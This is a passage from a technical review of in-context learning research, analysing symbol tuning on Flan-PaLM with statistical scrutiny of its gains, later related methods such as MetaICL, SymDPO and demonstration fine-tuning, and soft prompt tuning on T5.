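| 540 billion | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

Symbol tuning helped most when the prompt had an instruction but meaningless labels. Before symbol tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model did no better than chance on such prompts, even though the instruction described the task. On the institutions task it got only 12% right, against 33% for guessing. A model that scores so far below chance is probably giving answers that aren't among the allowed labels, such as "university" where the prompt calls for a symbol. In a separate test with one demonstration per class, the untuned models also did much worse than chance, and Wei and colleagues suggest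 a similar explanation, that Flan-PaLM had not recognised the symbols as labels.

Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning to answer with whatever symbols the prompt contains, rather than from better use of the input–label mapping. To check this, the researchers repeated the training but gave each demonstration a random symbol, so that the prompts had the same form but no rule to learn. When tested with unrelated labels, models trained this way did no better than untuned ones, and sometimes did worse. Familiarity with the form of the prompts is evidently not enough to produce the improvement. But the check isn't conclusive, because training on random labels also rewards a model for ignoring the mapping, which could have cancelled out a gain from learning how to answer.

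Despite its gains elsewhere, the 8-billion-parameter model got worse with relevant labels, losing 6.3 points when the prompt had an instruction and 7.3 when it didn't. After symbol tuning, it scored 58.2% with meaningless labels and 57.6% with meaningful ones when there was an instruction, and 52.8% and 54.3% when there wasn't. On average, it gained almost nothing from the labels' meaning. This fits the paper's explanation that a small model may learn to treat every label as arbitrary, even one that would have helped. The larger models still benefited from meaningful labels. Without an instruction, the 540-billion-parameter model scored 78.8% with them and 63.6% with symbols.

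The small model also did worse on general benchmarks. Its score fell from 49.5 to 47.5% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and from 36.2 to 33.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. When the prompts for BIG-Bench Hard asked it to write out its reasoning, its score fell from 30.5 to 17.7%. Wei and colleagues couldn't explain this. On some tasks with only two possible answers, its score fell from between 30 and 50% to below 5%, so it had probably stopped giving recognisable answers, perhaps because symbol tuning had trained it to produce only short labels. The larger models' scores on both benchmarks changed little.

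### Extra training and small test sets

To test whether any further training would have improved these models, Wei and colleagues also continued Flan-PaLM's ordinary instruction tuning for the same number of steps. On prompts with an instruction but no relevant labels, the 540-billion-parameter model's score rose from 70.7% to 73.6% with this extra instruction tuning and to 80.0% with symbol tuning. Extra training alone could therefore explain about a third of the 9.3-point gain from symbol tuning. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 42.4% to 44.4% with extra instruction tuning and to 58.2% with symbol tuning, so extra training could explain only 2.0 points of its 15.8-point gain.

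The paper omits this comparison for relevant labels, on the grounds that symbol tuning brought no significant improvement there, but its appendix gives the scores, which help in interpreting the small gains in the table. At 62 billion weights, the control averages 75.5% with an instruction and 70.8% without, the same as symbol tuning. At 540 billion without an instruction, the control scores higher, 79.8% to 78.8%. There is little reason to think that symbol tuning makes a large model better at using ordinary labels.

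The control also helps explain the 8-billion-parameter model's losses. When the prompt had an instruction, extra instruction tuning alone lowered that model's score by 4.0 points, so much of the 6.3-point loss may have nothing to do with symbols. Without an instruction, the extra tuning lowered the score by only 0.3 points, so symbol tuning accounts for almost all of the 7.3-point loss.

The test sets were small. Two of the eleven had 100 items and the rest had between 50 and 69, for a total of 704. If pᵢ is a model's accuracy on task i and nᵢ is the number of items, the standard error of the average over eleven tasks is

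SE = (1/11) √( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ ).

With the scores in the appendix, this comes to between 1.3 and 2 points for a single average. If we treat the two models' answers as independent, the difference between two averages has a 95% margin of error of about 4 to 5 points either way. The true margin is probably narrower because both models answered the same questions, but calculating it would require their answers to each item, which the paper doesn't report.

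By this standard, the gains of 0.8 to 2.2 points with relevant labels are within sampling error, and the 4.2 points gained by the 62-billion model with longer pretraining are borderline. All the gains with unrelated labels exceed the margin, though the 540-billion model's 5.5 points only just do. That model's advantage over the control is 4.1 points, which is within the margin, but with an instruction it rises to 6.4 points, which exceeds it.

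Wei and colleagues also report that with unrelated labels, a symbol-tuned model outperforms an untuned one roughly eight times its size. The differences range from 0.7 to 2.3 points, so it is safer to say that the smaller model matches the larger one. That is still useful, since the smaller model costs much less to run.

The margins are much wider for a single task. With 50 items and an accuracy of 80%, a difference between two models has a margin of about 16 points. Even so, two tasks clearly produced most of the average gain. When the 540-billion-parameter model had neither an instruction nor relevant labels, symbol tuning raised its score from 66 to 94% on overruling and from 62 to 92% on Twitter complaints. The average gain on the other nine tasks was 0.3 points, and on one of them, subjective sentences, the score fell from 77 to 60%. The average gain of 5.5 points across all eleven tasks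 is therefore little basis for expecting a similar gain on another task.

### List functions and Turing concepts

Symbol tuning used only classification tasks, in which the answer is always one of the labels in the prompt. Wei and colleagues also tested the models on list functions and simple Turing concepts, where the model has to construct the answer. A list function turns one list of numbers into another, for example by removing the last element. The model gets four pairs of lists and has to transform a fifth list in the same way. Simple Turing concepts are similar rules for binary strings, such as swapping 0s and 1s.

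| Model (weights) | List functions: before | Extra instruction tuning | Symbol tuning | Turing concepts: before | Extra instruction tuning | Symbol tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 19.2 | 23.1 | 37.4 | 17.6 | 16.5 | 32.9 |
| 62 billion | 56.1 | 56.3 | 67.2 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 76.5 |
| 62 billion, longer pretraining | 54.7 | 65.0 | 70.2 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 78.8 |
| 540 billion | 69.5 | 68.9 | 73.1 | 63.5 | 61.2 | 68.2 |

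On Google's research blog, Wei and colleagues report average improvements of 18.2 points on list functions and 15.3 on Turing concepts, but these figures are for the 8-billion-parameter model alone. Averaged over all four models, both gains are about 12 points. For the largest model, which has 540 billion parameters, they are 3.6 and 4.7. Every score on the Turing concepts is a multiple of 1/85, which suggests that the test had 85 items. If so, the largest model solved four more items after symbol tuning than before, which is within sampling error. Its gain on the list functions, which had 640 items, is also within sampling error.

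The improvement in the smaller models is harder to dismiss, and it counts against the idea that symbol tuning only teaches a model to pick from a list of labels. The 8-billion-parameter model scored even higher when trained with English words as its only symbols, reaching 42.5% on list functions and 52.9% on Turing concepts, so the improvement doesn't come from the integers among the training symbols.

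The simplest explanation is that the smaller models could already carry out many of these operations and became more likely to infer the rule from the demonstrations. That would explain the small gains at 540 billion weights, since the largest model may already have been doing so. It would also explain why a few tasks produced most of the gains. Five of the twenty list functions account for about three quarters of the 8-billion model's improvement, and its score on one of them rose from 18.8% to 87.5%. Its score stayed close to zero on several other functions.

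These results are not evidence that symbol tuning teaches a model new algorithms. The evaluation used the twenty list functions that people had found easiest and the Turing concepts with the shortest rules. Extra instruction tuning produced two thirds of the gain on list functions for the 62-billion-parameter model with longer pretraining, but did little for the other models.

### Flipped labels after symbol tuning

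The flipped-label experiment used the six tasks with two classes, with 400 test items in total. Because the researchers flipped the test answers too, a high score means a model followed the flipped labels. The last column of the table, calculated from the appendix, shows each symbol-tuned model's score on the same six tasks with ordinary labels and no instruction. A model that fully reversed its answers would score roughly the same in this experiment.

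| Model (weights) | Flan-PaLM | Extra instruction tuning | Symbol tuning | Full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 26.5 | 26.3 | 53.0 | 71.0 |
| 62 billion | 23.8 | 24.2 | 57.5 | 83.5 |
| 62 billion, longer pretraining | 27.3 | 26.5 | 62.3 | 85.5 |
| 540 billion | 20.7 | 19.2 | 54.7 | 86.3 |

Symbol tuning improved the three sizes of Flan-PaLM by 26.5, 33.7 and 34.0 points on flipped labels, even though the training data contained none. These gains are far outside sampling error, and extra instruction tuning produced nothing comparable. On average, the symbol-tuned models did about as well as the original PaLM models or better, which is why Wei and colleagues describe symbol tuning as restoring an ability that instruction tuning had removed.

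But the averages start far below chance and end close to it. The paper describes the final averages as not significantly better than guessing. With 400 items, an average near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the description is right for the 8- and 540-billion-parameter models but slightly understates the results of the two 62-billion-parameter models. All four models remain well short of a full reversal.

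A model can average near 50% without guessing. The symbol-tuned models scored much better than chance on overruling, subjective sentences and Twitter complaints, but they did worse on hate speech, drug reactions and unfair terms, which lowered their averages. They learned to follow flipped labels on some tasks but not on others. Overruling and complaints are also the two tasks on which the 540-billion-parameter model gained most with unrelated labels, which suggests that it can easily learn these distinctions from a few demonstrations.

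### Changing the training data

Wei and colleagues retrained the 8- and 62-billion-parameter models several times on different data to find which parts of the method mattered. They used the same eleven tasks as before.

Symbol tuning on only one or two datasets still improved performance with unrelated labels, but worsened it with relevant ones. A model tuned on symbols in only one kind of task may learn to ignore label words without getting much better at finding rules in general. Using more datasets helped, though the gains showed some sign of levelling off towards 22. The 62-billion-parameter models benefited more from additional datasets than the 8-billion-parameter model.

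The researchers mixed in instruction-tuning data to try to prevent the small model's losses, expecting ordinary prompts to help it retain the meanings of label words, but the losses persisted. A mixture with only about 16% symbol-tuning data already produced most of the changes in the four main settings, both good and bad, and raising the share further made little difference. However, models of every size followed flipped labels better as the share of symbol-tuning data increased. The researchers therefore recommend using symbol-tuning data alone.

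Cutting the number of symbols of each type from 10,000 to 1,000, 100 or even 10 lowered performance only slightly, though the 8-billion-parameter model was more sensitive than the others. The type of symbol mattered far more. These are the results for the 62-billion-parameter model after training with only one type, compared with no symbol tuning and with the full mixture.

| Symbols in training | Flipped labels | Relevant labels only | Instruction only | Neither |
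|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Flan-PaLM) | 23.8 | 70.0 | 57.0 | 50.5 |
| Integers | 30.7 | 70.4 | 65.4 | 52.7 |
| Letter combinations | 33.5 | 70.1 | 70.8 | 59.4 |
| English words | 54.2 | 73.4 | 71.4 | 60.7 |
| All three | 57.5 | 70.8 | 71.4 | 60.3 |

Tuning on letter combinations gives nearly the full benefit with unrelated labels, but the model still mostly cannot follow flipped labels. Tuning on English words improves both. The other 62-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern. Symbol tuning can therefore teach a model to learn a mapping from demonstrations without teaching it much about setting aside what a word means, so the two skills are partly separate.

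A likely reason is that a string such as "KVA" has little meaning for a model to disregard. If "peter" marks negative reviews in one prompt and something else in the next, the model learns not to rely on a label's usual meaning. In Gao and Gao's later terms, training on letter combinations would raise R, the influence of the demonstrations, while training on words would both raise R and lower P, the influence of word meaning. This explanation is inferred from test scores, since Wei and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals.

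The 8-billion-parameter model's results support this reading. When it was tuned with only English words as symbols, it scored 56.6% with relevant labels and no instruction, down from 61.6% before symbol tuning. When it was tuned with integers instead, it scored 65.5% and still gained more than 9 points with unrelated labels. Using integers thus avoids the small model's losses, but the integer-tuned version scores only 33.3% with flipped labels.

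### A smaller gain on Llama-2

Only one independent rerun of the main experiment appears to exist, in *Investigating the Effectiveness of HyperTuning via Gisting* (Phang, 2024). Phang was trying to compress demonstrations into a short sequence of vectors and needed a symbol-tuned model for comparison. He symbol-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-2, which had no previous instruction tuning, and tested it on the same eleven tasks without instructions or relevant labels. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, and the scores are averages over ten random draws of labels.

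Accuracy rose 3.6 points, from 60.3 to 63.9%, compared with a gain of 8.6 points for Flan-PaLM at 8 billion weights. Scores on overruling and Twitter complaints again accounted for most of the gain, rising by 13.4 and 18.6 points. The score for institutions fell from 71.1 to 58.4%, and the score for unfair terms of service fell from 77.2 to 70.6%. Phang had no control model that received other training of the same length, so his result supports the direction of the original finding more than its size.

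The difference in size may be partly due to scoring. Phang counted whichever allowed label the model found most probable as its answer, so the model couldn't lose points by answering with a word that wasn't a label, as Flan-PaLM seems to have done. Llama-2 also scored much higher than Flan-PaLM before tuning, which left it less room to improve, although the extra demonstrations must have helped raise that score too.

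Phang also had a problem with the symbols. The integers in the training data had at most four digits, while those in the original test had five. His symbol-tuned model had learned that numerical labels never have more than four digits, so it gave five-digit labels almost no probability and did very badly. He shortened the test integers to get the results above. Symbol tuning is meant to make a model accept any string as a label, but this model had learned an accidental regularity in its training labels. Wei and colleagues don't report any such problem with Flan-PaLM.

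Later models have also left less room for improvement on these tasks. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, ran the eleven tasks on Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google. With demonstrations alone and no further training, the version with 9 billion weights averaged 82.1%, about the same as the 82.2% that Flan-PaLM averaged at 540 billion with relevant labels and an instruction. The comparison is loose because Bornschein and colleagues tried up to 20 demonstrations and reported the score for whichever number worked best. Even so, a current model might not gain as much from symbol tuning as Flan-PaLM did. Neither paper reports a test of a symbol-tuned model on flipped labels, so the evidence for the largest gains still comes from one group and one family of models.

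### When the demonstrations are wrong

The strongest reason for caution about symbol tuning comes from its flipped-label results. If the labels were flipped by an annotator's mistake, the scores reverse, provided that the models always answer with one of the two labels. Flan-PaLM with 540 billion weights would ignore the mistake and answer correctly 79.3% of the time before symbol tuning and 45.3% of the time after it, so the 34-point gain in the original scoring would become a 34-point loss.

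Symbol tuning rewards the model for following the demonstrations in every training prompt, and those demonstrations are correct except for errors already in the datasets. The training therefore doesn't help the model distinguish a careless annotator's mistakes from labels that a user has redefined on purpose.

Mistakes repeated throughout a prompt are probably rarer than scattered ones, and the objection is weaker for scattered mistakes. Their effect depends largely on how the model combines its demonstrations. For example, a model might consider only the four demonstrations that belong to the same class as the new input, each with a 10% chance of carrying the wrong label. If the model copies one of their labels, it is misled 10% of the time. If it follows the majority and guesses when there is a tie, it is misled only 2.8% of the time. When 30% of the labels are wrong, the figures are 30%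 and about 22%, so following the majority offers much less protection.

Symbol tuning might teach a model either to compare several demonstrations or to copy the label of the most similar one. The prompts contain up to ten demonstrations per class, so the model has plenty to compare. But since the labels are nearly always correct, copying would usually work just as well, and training would do little to encourage a more careful method.

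No published experiment appears to settle this by giving a symbol-tuned model demonstrations in which some labels are wrong. Wei and colleagues tested their models with labels that were all correct or all flipped, and used random labels only in training. Work on label noise suggests that the question matters in practice. Kang and Song (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, consider wrong labels inevitable in real-world annotation. They report that such labels make in-context learning less accurate, and they propose a method to limit the damage. It would be easy to design an experiment that raises the share of flipped labels in steps, as *Larger Language Models* did, and compares the same model before and after symbol tuning.

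The risk also depends on the kind of labels in the prompt. With ordinary labels, a strong prior can correct an annotator's errors, and training on English words seems to weaken this protection. Unrelated labels give a model no useful prior, so symbol tuning has little protection to weaken. A developer who expects more labeling mistakes than deliberate changes in what labels mean could train on letter combinations instead. At 62 billion parameters, a model trained this way keeps almost all of the gain with unrelated labels, and it still gives the original answer about two times in three when every ordinary label is flipped.

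## Later methods that train on labelled examples in the prompt

Symbol tuning adds demonstrations to a model's training prompts and removes the meaning from their labels. Other researchers have made one or both of these changes with other models, and in translation and image captioning as well as classification. Training on demonstrations raised scores in most of their experiments, but some of the trained models made little use of the demonstrations in their prompts, and others copied answers unrelated to the question.

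### Unrelated words as labels in MetaICL

MetaICL (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), which came before symbol tuning, trains a model on demonstrations with ordinary labels. The researchers started from GPT-2 Large, which has about 770 million weights. At each step they picked a dataset, drew 17 items from it, and trained the model to give the label of the last item after seeing the other 16 with their labels. The prompts had no instructions. They used 142 datasets in all and always tested the model on tasks it had not trained on.

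The training tasks had to be varied for the training to help much. On one set of 26 test tasks, GPT-2 scored 38.2 without extra training and 45.6 after training on 13 datasets of many kinds. It scored 38.8 after training on 13 datasets that covered only sentiment, topics and offensive language.

An appendix to the paper already contains the main idea of symbol tuning. Min and colleagues wanted to know whether their model could learn a task from labels that gave no hint of it, so they replaced the labels with unrelated English words, such as "apple" for "entailment" and "orange" for "not entailment". They then trained a second version of the model with such words as labels, chosen at random for each training prompt. The table gives average macro-F1 scores, which weight every class equally, on 20 unseen classification tasks. Random guessing scores 36.0.

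| Extra training of GPT-2 Large | Test with ordinary labels | Test with unrelated words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 30.5 |
| Demonstrations with ordinary labels | 43.4 | 30.1 |
| Demonstrations with unrelated words | 40.7 | 43.5 |

Training on ordinary labels did not improve performance on prompts with unrelated labels. This is consistent with later experiments, also led by Min, in which random labels affected MetaICL less than the other models. Training with unrelated words as labels raised performance by 13.4 points on prompts with unrelated labels and lowered it by 2.7 points on prompts with ordinary labels.

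The improvement must have come from using the demonstrations, because a model trained on the same tasks without them scored only 23.1 with unrelated words. It can't have come from learning which answers were allowed, as some of Flan-PaLM's gain from symbol tuning might have, because the researchers always took the allowed label to which the model gave the highest probability.

After training on unrelated words, GPT-2 did slightly better with those words than with real labels. The smallest Flan-PaLM also lost nearly all the benefit of meaningful labels, so this may be a general risk for small models. The gain was less impressive with the channel method, where training on unrelated words raised the score with such words from 36.5 to 39.5 but lowered the score with ordinary labels from 50.7 to 47.1. Min and colleagues call the overall performance relatively poor.

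### Symbols as answers to questions about images

Some models accept images as well as text, and a demonstration for them can consist of an image, a question and an answer. In *SymDPO*, Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report that such models tend to ignore the images in demonstrations. When the researchers replaced these images with blanks or removed them, the open model OpenFlamingo did as well or better. In one example, the demonstrations show a dog named Cheems and a cat named Duanwu. When asked to name the dog in a new picture, OpenFlamingo answered "Duanwu".

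To make the model use the demonstration images, the method replaces the answers with symbols. Each prompt contains several questions of the same kind, such as whether an object is narrow or wide. In one prompt, "rhondda" replaces "narrow" and "odwyer" replaces "wide". The prompt ends with a new image and question, and the correct answer is the symbol used for the same property in the demonstrations. A model may recognize that the new object is narrow without the earlier images, but it needs them to determine that "rhondda" stands for "narrow".

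Symbol tuning would train the model to produce the correct symbol. Jia and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead, which gives the model a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and trains it to make the first more probable relative to the second. For a prompt x with preferred answer y₁ and rejected answer y₂, the training minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x) − log π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x) ] ).

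Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the model before training, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the comparison. When training starts, the two models are identical, so the term in brackets is zero. It grows as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one.

If the rejected answer is a symbol such as "odwyer", the model can't succeed by copying just any symbol from the prompt. But in some training prompts the rejected answer is an ordinary word, and a model could get those right just by learning to answer with symbols.

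The training used 10,000 prompts and took about an hour on eight graphics processors. The tests used ordinary answers and covered two sizes of OpenFlamingo and a third model, IDEFICS, with 4, 8 or 16 demonstrations. The table gives results for the 9-billion-weight IDEFICS with 16 demonstrations. The caption scores measure agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100. The other three columns show the percentage of correct answers.

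| Training | COCO captions | Flickr captions | VQAv2 questions | OK-VQA questions | TextVQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 64.5 | 57.0 | 48.4 | 27.9 |
| DPO with ordinary answers | 99.6 | 64.7 | 57.2 | 43.8 | 28.8 |
| DPO with symbols | 107.9 | 69.3 | 58.2 | 50.6 | 29.3 |

Most of these gains are the largest in the study. Averaged over all models and numbers of demonstrations, symbols improved question answering by only about 1 point. Still, scores rose in all 45 comparisons, whereas DPO with ordinary answers never added as much as a point. The symbols therefore seem to matter, although the paper gives no margins of error. Two of its tables also give different VQAv2 scores, 46.2 and 45.8, for the smaller OpenFlamingo in the same setting with four demonstrations. That difference is as large as some of the reported gains.

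Repeating the test without the demonstrations' images gives better evidence. After training with symbols, OpenFlamingo performed clearly worse when these images were removed, so it had started to use the images. It also made better use of demonstrations that resembled the new image. Choosing such demonstrations had lowered the original model's scores on Flickr captions by 1.5 to 5.2 points, but it raised the trained model's scores by 0.8 to 2.9 points.

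Plain symbol tuning on the same data did much worse and even damaged captioning. Jia and colleagues think a model learns too little when it sees only the right answer. Another possibility is that training on one-word symbols teaches a model to give short answers, which would make its captions worse. This would also fit the small Flan-PaLM's trouble writing out its reasoning. DPO may avoid the problem because the preferred and rejected answers are often equally short, so training doesn't favor brevity.

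The model didn't train on captioning, but it did train on data from VQAv2, so the VQAv2 test contains only new examples of a familiar task. No test used symbols or swapped answers. The study therefore gives some reason to think that training on arbitrary labels helps a model with ordinary demonstrations, but it doesn't show whether the model would follow a prompt that redefines labels.

Results with speech were less consistent. In *Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning* (2025), a model reads written demonstrations and then classifies a spoken query. After fine-tuning on symbols, its score in one test rose from 20.9 to 45.6 with more demonstrations. In another, it rose from 0.8 to 25.2 and then stopped improving. Fine-tuning on random labels instead worked better in that second test, reaching 47.0, but worse in a third, where it ended at 54.3 and fine-tuning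 on symbols reached 63.2.

### Demonstrations and fine-tuning for a single task

A developer who cares about only one task can train on that task directly. Bornschein and colleagues considered three ways to use a small number of labelled examples: putting them in the prompt, fine-tuning on them, and fine-tuning on prompts that contain them as demonstrations. They tested the trained models on new items of the same task, so a model could do well by learning the task in its weights, without learning to use demonstrations in general.

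In one of the tasks, Navigate, the model must decide whether a list of movements leads back to the starting point. A training prompt for the combined method contains several of these questions, each followed by the answer "Yes" or "No". The model trains on every answer, so it predicts the first with no demonstrations, the second with one, and so on. At test time, the prompt again includes items from the training set as demonstrations.

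The researchers compared the three options on 23 difficult reasoning tasks, using Gemma-2 models of three sizes. The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

| Weights | Labelled examples | Prompting alone | Fine-tuning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 30 | 37.2 | 27.3 | 55.3 |
| 9 billion | 30 | 57.1 | 52.8 | 68.7 |
| 27 billion | 30 | 64.6 | 62.6 | 72.3 |
| 2 billion | about 150 | 37.6 | 50.7 | 67.5 |
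| 9 billion | about 150 | 56.6 | 69.7 | 78.7 |
| 27 billion | about 150 | 64.2 | 72.6 | 81.8 |

Prompting did better than fine-tuning with 30 examples and worse with 150, because it gained nothing from the additional data. Combining the two beat the better one by 8 to 18 points. With only a handful of examples, the combination typically did about as well as prompting. It also learned faster than fine-tuning alone on an artificial task with 20-digit strings of zeros and ones. The largest model reached 100% on this task with about 30 examples using the combination and about 100 examples using fine-tuning alone. With prompting alone, it reached about 2% at best, even with 300 examples in the prompt.

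Some of this advantage may not come from learning a rule from the prompt. On eight of the tasks, Bornschein and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations and found that the first helped most, while those beyond the fifth brought no further improvement. A single demonstration has only one label, so it can't show how two classes differ, but it can show the form of the answer. Longer prompts also give the model more answers to train on at each step, which the researchers note is similar to training on larger batches.

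The gains were smaller on the eleven tasks from the symbol-tuning paper. The 2-billion-weight model averaged 74.9% with prompting, 77.7% with fine-tuning and 84.3% with both, while the 27-billion-weight model averaged 82.5%, 82.6% and 86.4%. With both methods, the 2-billion-weight model nearly matched the best symbol-tuned Flan-PaLM, which averaged 84.4% and has 270 times as many weights. But Gemma trained on dozens of labelled items from each test task, whereas Flan-PaLM saw only four demonstrations per class. The comparison can help someone choose a model for a single task, but it doesn't show which method better prepares a model for a new task.

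Bornschein and colleagues tested flipped labels by swapping "Yes" and "No" in Navigate. They also flipped the test answers, so a high score means the 27-billion-weight model followed the new labels. At first the model did worse than chance with every method, because its prior favoured the original labels. It continued to do poorly with prompting alone, but did much better with fine-tuning and best with the two combined.

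With fewer than ten examples, fine-tuning alone scored higher than the other methods. The researchers explain that it was closer to guessing, while the other methods solved the task correctly but gave the answer under the old label, which put their scores below 50%. Adding a sentence to the prompts saying that all answers were reversed helped both forms of fine-tuning considerably.

Symbol-tuned Flan-PaLM had never trained on flipped labels, so it had to infer the reversal from each prompt. Gemma trained on as many as 150 flipped answers, and could have stored the new meaning of "Yes" in its weights instead. A model fine-tuned this way would learn an annotator's systematic mistake just as readily. Bornschein and colleagues don't report whether the trained model could go back to the ordinary meanings if a later prompt used them.

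### Models that copy answers from the prompt

Bornschein and colleagues chose their demonstrations at random. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of demonstrations largely determines what a model learns from such training. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights to translate from English into German, Hindi, Lithuanian and Tamil. They used two test sets for each language, which gave 32 configurations. Most training prompts contained up to five translated sentences, followed by a new sentence to translate. The researchers picked these demonstrations at random in one version of the training, and in another chose the sentences worded most like the new one.

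In almost all of the 32 configurations, models trained on random demonstrations translated about equally well however similar the demonstrations in the prompt were to the new sentence. When the prompt contained a close match, they did worse than models trained without demonstrations. Random demonstrations seldom help with a translation, so these models learned to rely on their weights rather than the prompt.

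Models that trained on similar demonstrations benefited from a close match, but they were usually the weakest when the prompt contained nothing related. Sometimes they copied a demonstration's translation instead of translating the new sentence. One model, given "The list below contains adverse reactions seen in clinical trials" to translate into Lithuanian, returned the translation of a demonstration about the amount of lactose in a tablet. Another, given a sentence about an Iraq Study Group report to translate into Tamil, answered with a demonstration about a fire at an Iraqi prison, which had only the word "Iraq" in common with the new sentence.

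To measure this tendency, Malu and colleagues put a paraphrase of the new sentence into the prompt and shuffled the translations so that every demonstration had the wrong one. A model that matches inputs should return the translation that now follows the paraphrase. An answer that resembles one of the other translations counts as copying. Models trained on similar demonstrations scored higher on this measure than other models.

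The measure is flawed because one of the other translations is the correct translation of the new sentence, so a model that ignored the prompt and translated well would also appear to be copying. This flaw can't explain the main result, since scores fell for the models that relied most on their weights. But the score doesn't measure how often models copy, and Malu and colleagues describe it as a stress test. They say training on similar demonstrations mildly raises the tendency to copy, but they don't report how often a model copies a whole sentence in normal use.

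Their remedy is to train on a mixture of prompts. Half have random demonstrations, a quarter have similar ones, and a quarter have one similar demonstration among random ones. In a tenth of the first two kinds, they also insert a paraphrase of the new sentence with its correct translation. Models trained on this mixture were among the best at every level of similarity. The approach also worked well for database queries and for a task that turns requests in three languages into formal commands.

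The paper attributes part of this success to the contrast between related and unrelated demonstrations within a single prompt, but its evidence for this is weak. Without the paraphrases, a simple mixture of random prompts and similar prompts did equally well. Including a paraphrase in every prompt greatly reduced accuracy when the test demonstrations were unrelated. The safest conclusion is that training should include both helpful and unhelpful demonstrations.

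### Copying in classification

Copying is easy to notice in translation, because the right answer is rarely in the prompt. In classification with demonstrations of every class, the right answer is always there. Suppose a model simply copies the label of the demonstration most similar to the new input, and that this demonstration belongs to the right class with probability q. If a task has two labels and a share r of the demonstrations carry the wrong one, the model's accuracy against the original labels is

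q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r.

With q = 0.85, the model scores 85% whether the labels are all correct or replaced with "foo" and "bar". If every label is flipped, it scores 15% against the original labels and therefore 85% against the flipped ones. It would appear to learn unrelated labels and follow redefinitions, although it never learns what separates the classes. With one label in ten wrong, its score drops to 78%. If the prompt contains nothing similar to the new input, q may fall to 0.5, which means the model is guessing.

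A model can therefore depend more on its demonstrations without having learned the rule behind their labels. If a user has redefined the labels, a model that copies labels from similar demonstrations works as long as the prompt includes a close match to the new input, but it also repeats annotators' mistakes.

Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025) train something close to this copying step directly in *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*. They reward a model for attending to the labels in the prompt that match the correct answer and penalise it for attending to the others. They train on attention instead of the final output to save computation. But the reward depends only on the label word, so if an annotator has marked a hostile review "positive" and the new review is favourable, the training also rewards attention to the mistaken label.

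Whether symbol tuning teaches copying is still an open question. Malu and colleagues didn't test classification, and their models could learn a fixed task in their weights. Symbol tuning prevents this by changing the symbols with every prompt, so random demonstrations shouldn't teach the model to ignore the prompt in the same way. The gains on list functions, where the answer isn't in the prompt, are also evidence against pure copying.

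An experiment could distinguish copying a label from inferring the task by controlling whether copying is possible. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes such a design for a small network. Each sequence pairs items with labels according to one of several tasks, and the network has to label a final item. The experimenters set the probability that this item has already appeared in the sequence with its label. The network can copy the label if it has, but otherwise must infer from the other pairs which task applies and recall the label that this task gives the item. The equivalent for a symbol-tuned model would be to remove the demonstrations most similar to each test item and measure how far accuracy falls.

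## Soft prompt tuning on T5

Prompt tuning trains only a soft prompt, whereas symbol tuning and related methods train a model's weights on demonstrations. Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning in 2021 on five sizes of T5, from 77 million to 11 billion weights. Their largest model did as well with a soft prompt as with full fine-tuning. They also reported that soft prompts work better than full fine-tuning on texts unlike the training data, but that result depends heavily on a single dataset.

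### From a review to a soft prompt

Suppose the task is to label film reviews and the input is "I laughed all the way through." T5 splits the text into n tokens and looks up a vector of e numbers for each one, which gives a matrix X with n rows and e columns. In the largest T5, e is 4,096. Prompt tuning places another matrix, P, with p rows of the same width, in front of X. The model processes the combined matrix [P; X] as if all of it were ordinary text, and gives some probability to the correct output Y, here the word "positive". Training looks for the soft prompt that makes the correct outputs in the dataset as probable as possible:

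P* = argmax over P of Σ log Pr(Y | [P; X]; θ).

θ stands for the model's weights. At each training step, backpropagation calculates how a small change to each number in P would affect the probability of the correct output. The calculation runs back through the whole model, but training updates only P.

A soft prompt has p × e trained values, so the five-vector prompt mentioned earlier has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480. Lester and colleagues used 100 vectors by default, which gives 409,600 values, or about 0.004% of the model's size.

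A written prompt also reaches the model as a series of vectors, but each has to match a token in the model's vocabulary. The vectors in a soft prompt can take any values, so training can improve them in small steps, which isn't possible when choosing between words.

Two related methods, prefix tuning and P-tuning, have names similar to prompt tuning. Prefix tuning also freezes the model's weights, but it adds trained activations (the intermediate values that a network computes) at every layer instead of only at the input. P-tuning inserts trained vectors at several places in the input, following a human-designed pattern. According to Lester and colleagues, it performed well on difficult language tasks only when the model's weights were trained too.

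T5 was originally trained to produce the pieces missing from a text, each introduced by a special marker, so it had never written an ordinary answer. Full fine-tuning easily corrects this, but a soft prompt can't change the model's weights. Lester and colleagues therefore trained T5 to continue ordinary text for another 100,000 steps, a tenth of the original number. They did this once and used the result for every task. Without this extra training, the middle sizes of T5 never learned to give an allowed label on many tasks and scored 0%. Usually they copied part of the input or returned nothing.

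### Matching full fine-tuning at 11 billion weights

The main test was SuperGLUE, a collection of eight English tasks that include answering questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and working out what a pronoun refers to. In the smaller models, soft prompts did clearly worse than full fine-tuning, but the gap shrank as the models grew. At 11 billion weights it was gone, even against a stronger baseline fine-tuned on all eight tasks together. Soft prompts averaged 90.5 points at that size.

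GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, had scored 71.8 with demonstrations in its prompt. Even a T5 with 783 million weights scored higher with a soft prompt. But GPT-3 had only a few demonstrations per task, while the soft prompts were trained on whole datasets, the largest of which has more than 100,000 items. The result shows that a soft prompt can use far more labelled data than fits in a written prompt, but it isn't a fair test of which method learns more from the same examples.

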